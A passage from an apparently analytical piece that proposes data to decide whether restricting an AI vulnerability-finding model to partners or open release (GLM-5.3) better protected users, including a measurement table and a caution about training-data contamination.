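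### Data that would separate the two cases

| What to measure | Result that would support restriction | Result that would support broad access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When partners found each flaw, when maintainers fixed it and when users installed the fix | Most users had the fix before a comparable open model arrived | Most users did not |
| Which of the partners' flaws GLM-5.3 can find in the software as it was in April | Many of them, so the partners closed holes that attackers would have found | Few of them, so attackers would have found other holes anyway |
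| Attacks since August on software that partners had checked and on similar software they had not | Clearly fewer on the checked software | No real difference |
| Fixes at companies just inside and just outside the partner programmes | Similar numbers, so exclusion cost little | Far more inside, so exclusion cost a lot |

Anthropic and its partners hold most of the data for the first row, and publishing the data a few months after each fix would give attackers little help. The last two rows are harder to interpret because partners probably chose to check their most important software, which attackers probably also prefer.

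Anyone with enough computing power could try the second test now, since GLM-5.3's weights are public. But Mozilla and others published many of their fixes before August, so GLM-5.3's training data may include some of them, and the model could appear to discover a flaw it learned about in training. Researchers would get a more reliable result by using flaws whose fixes were published only after the model's training ended.
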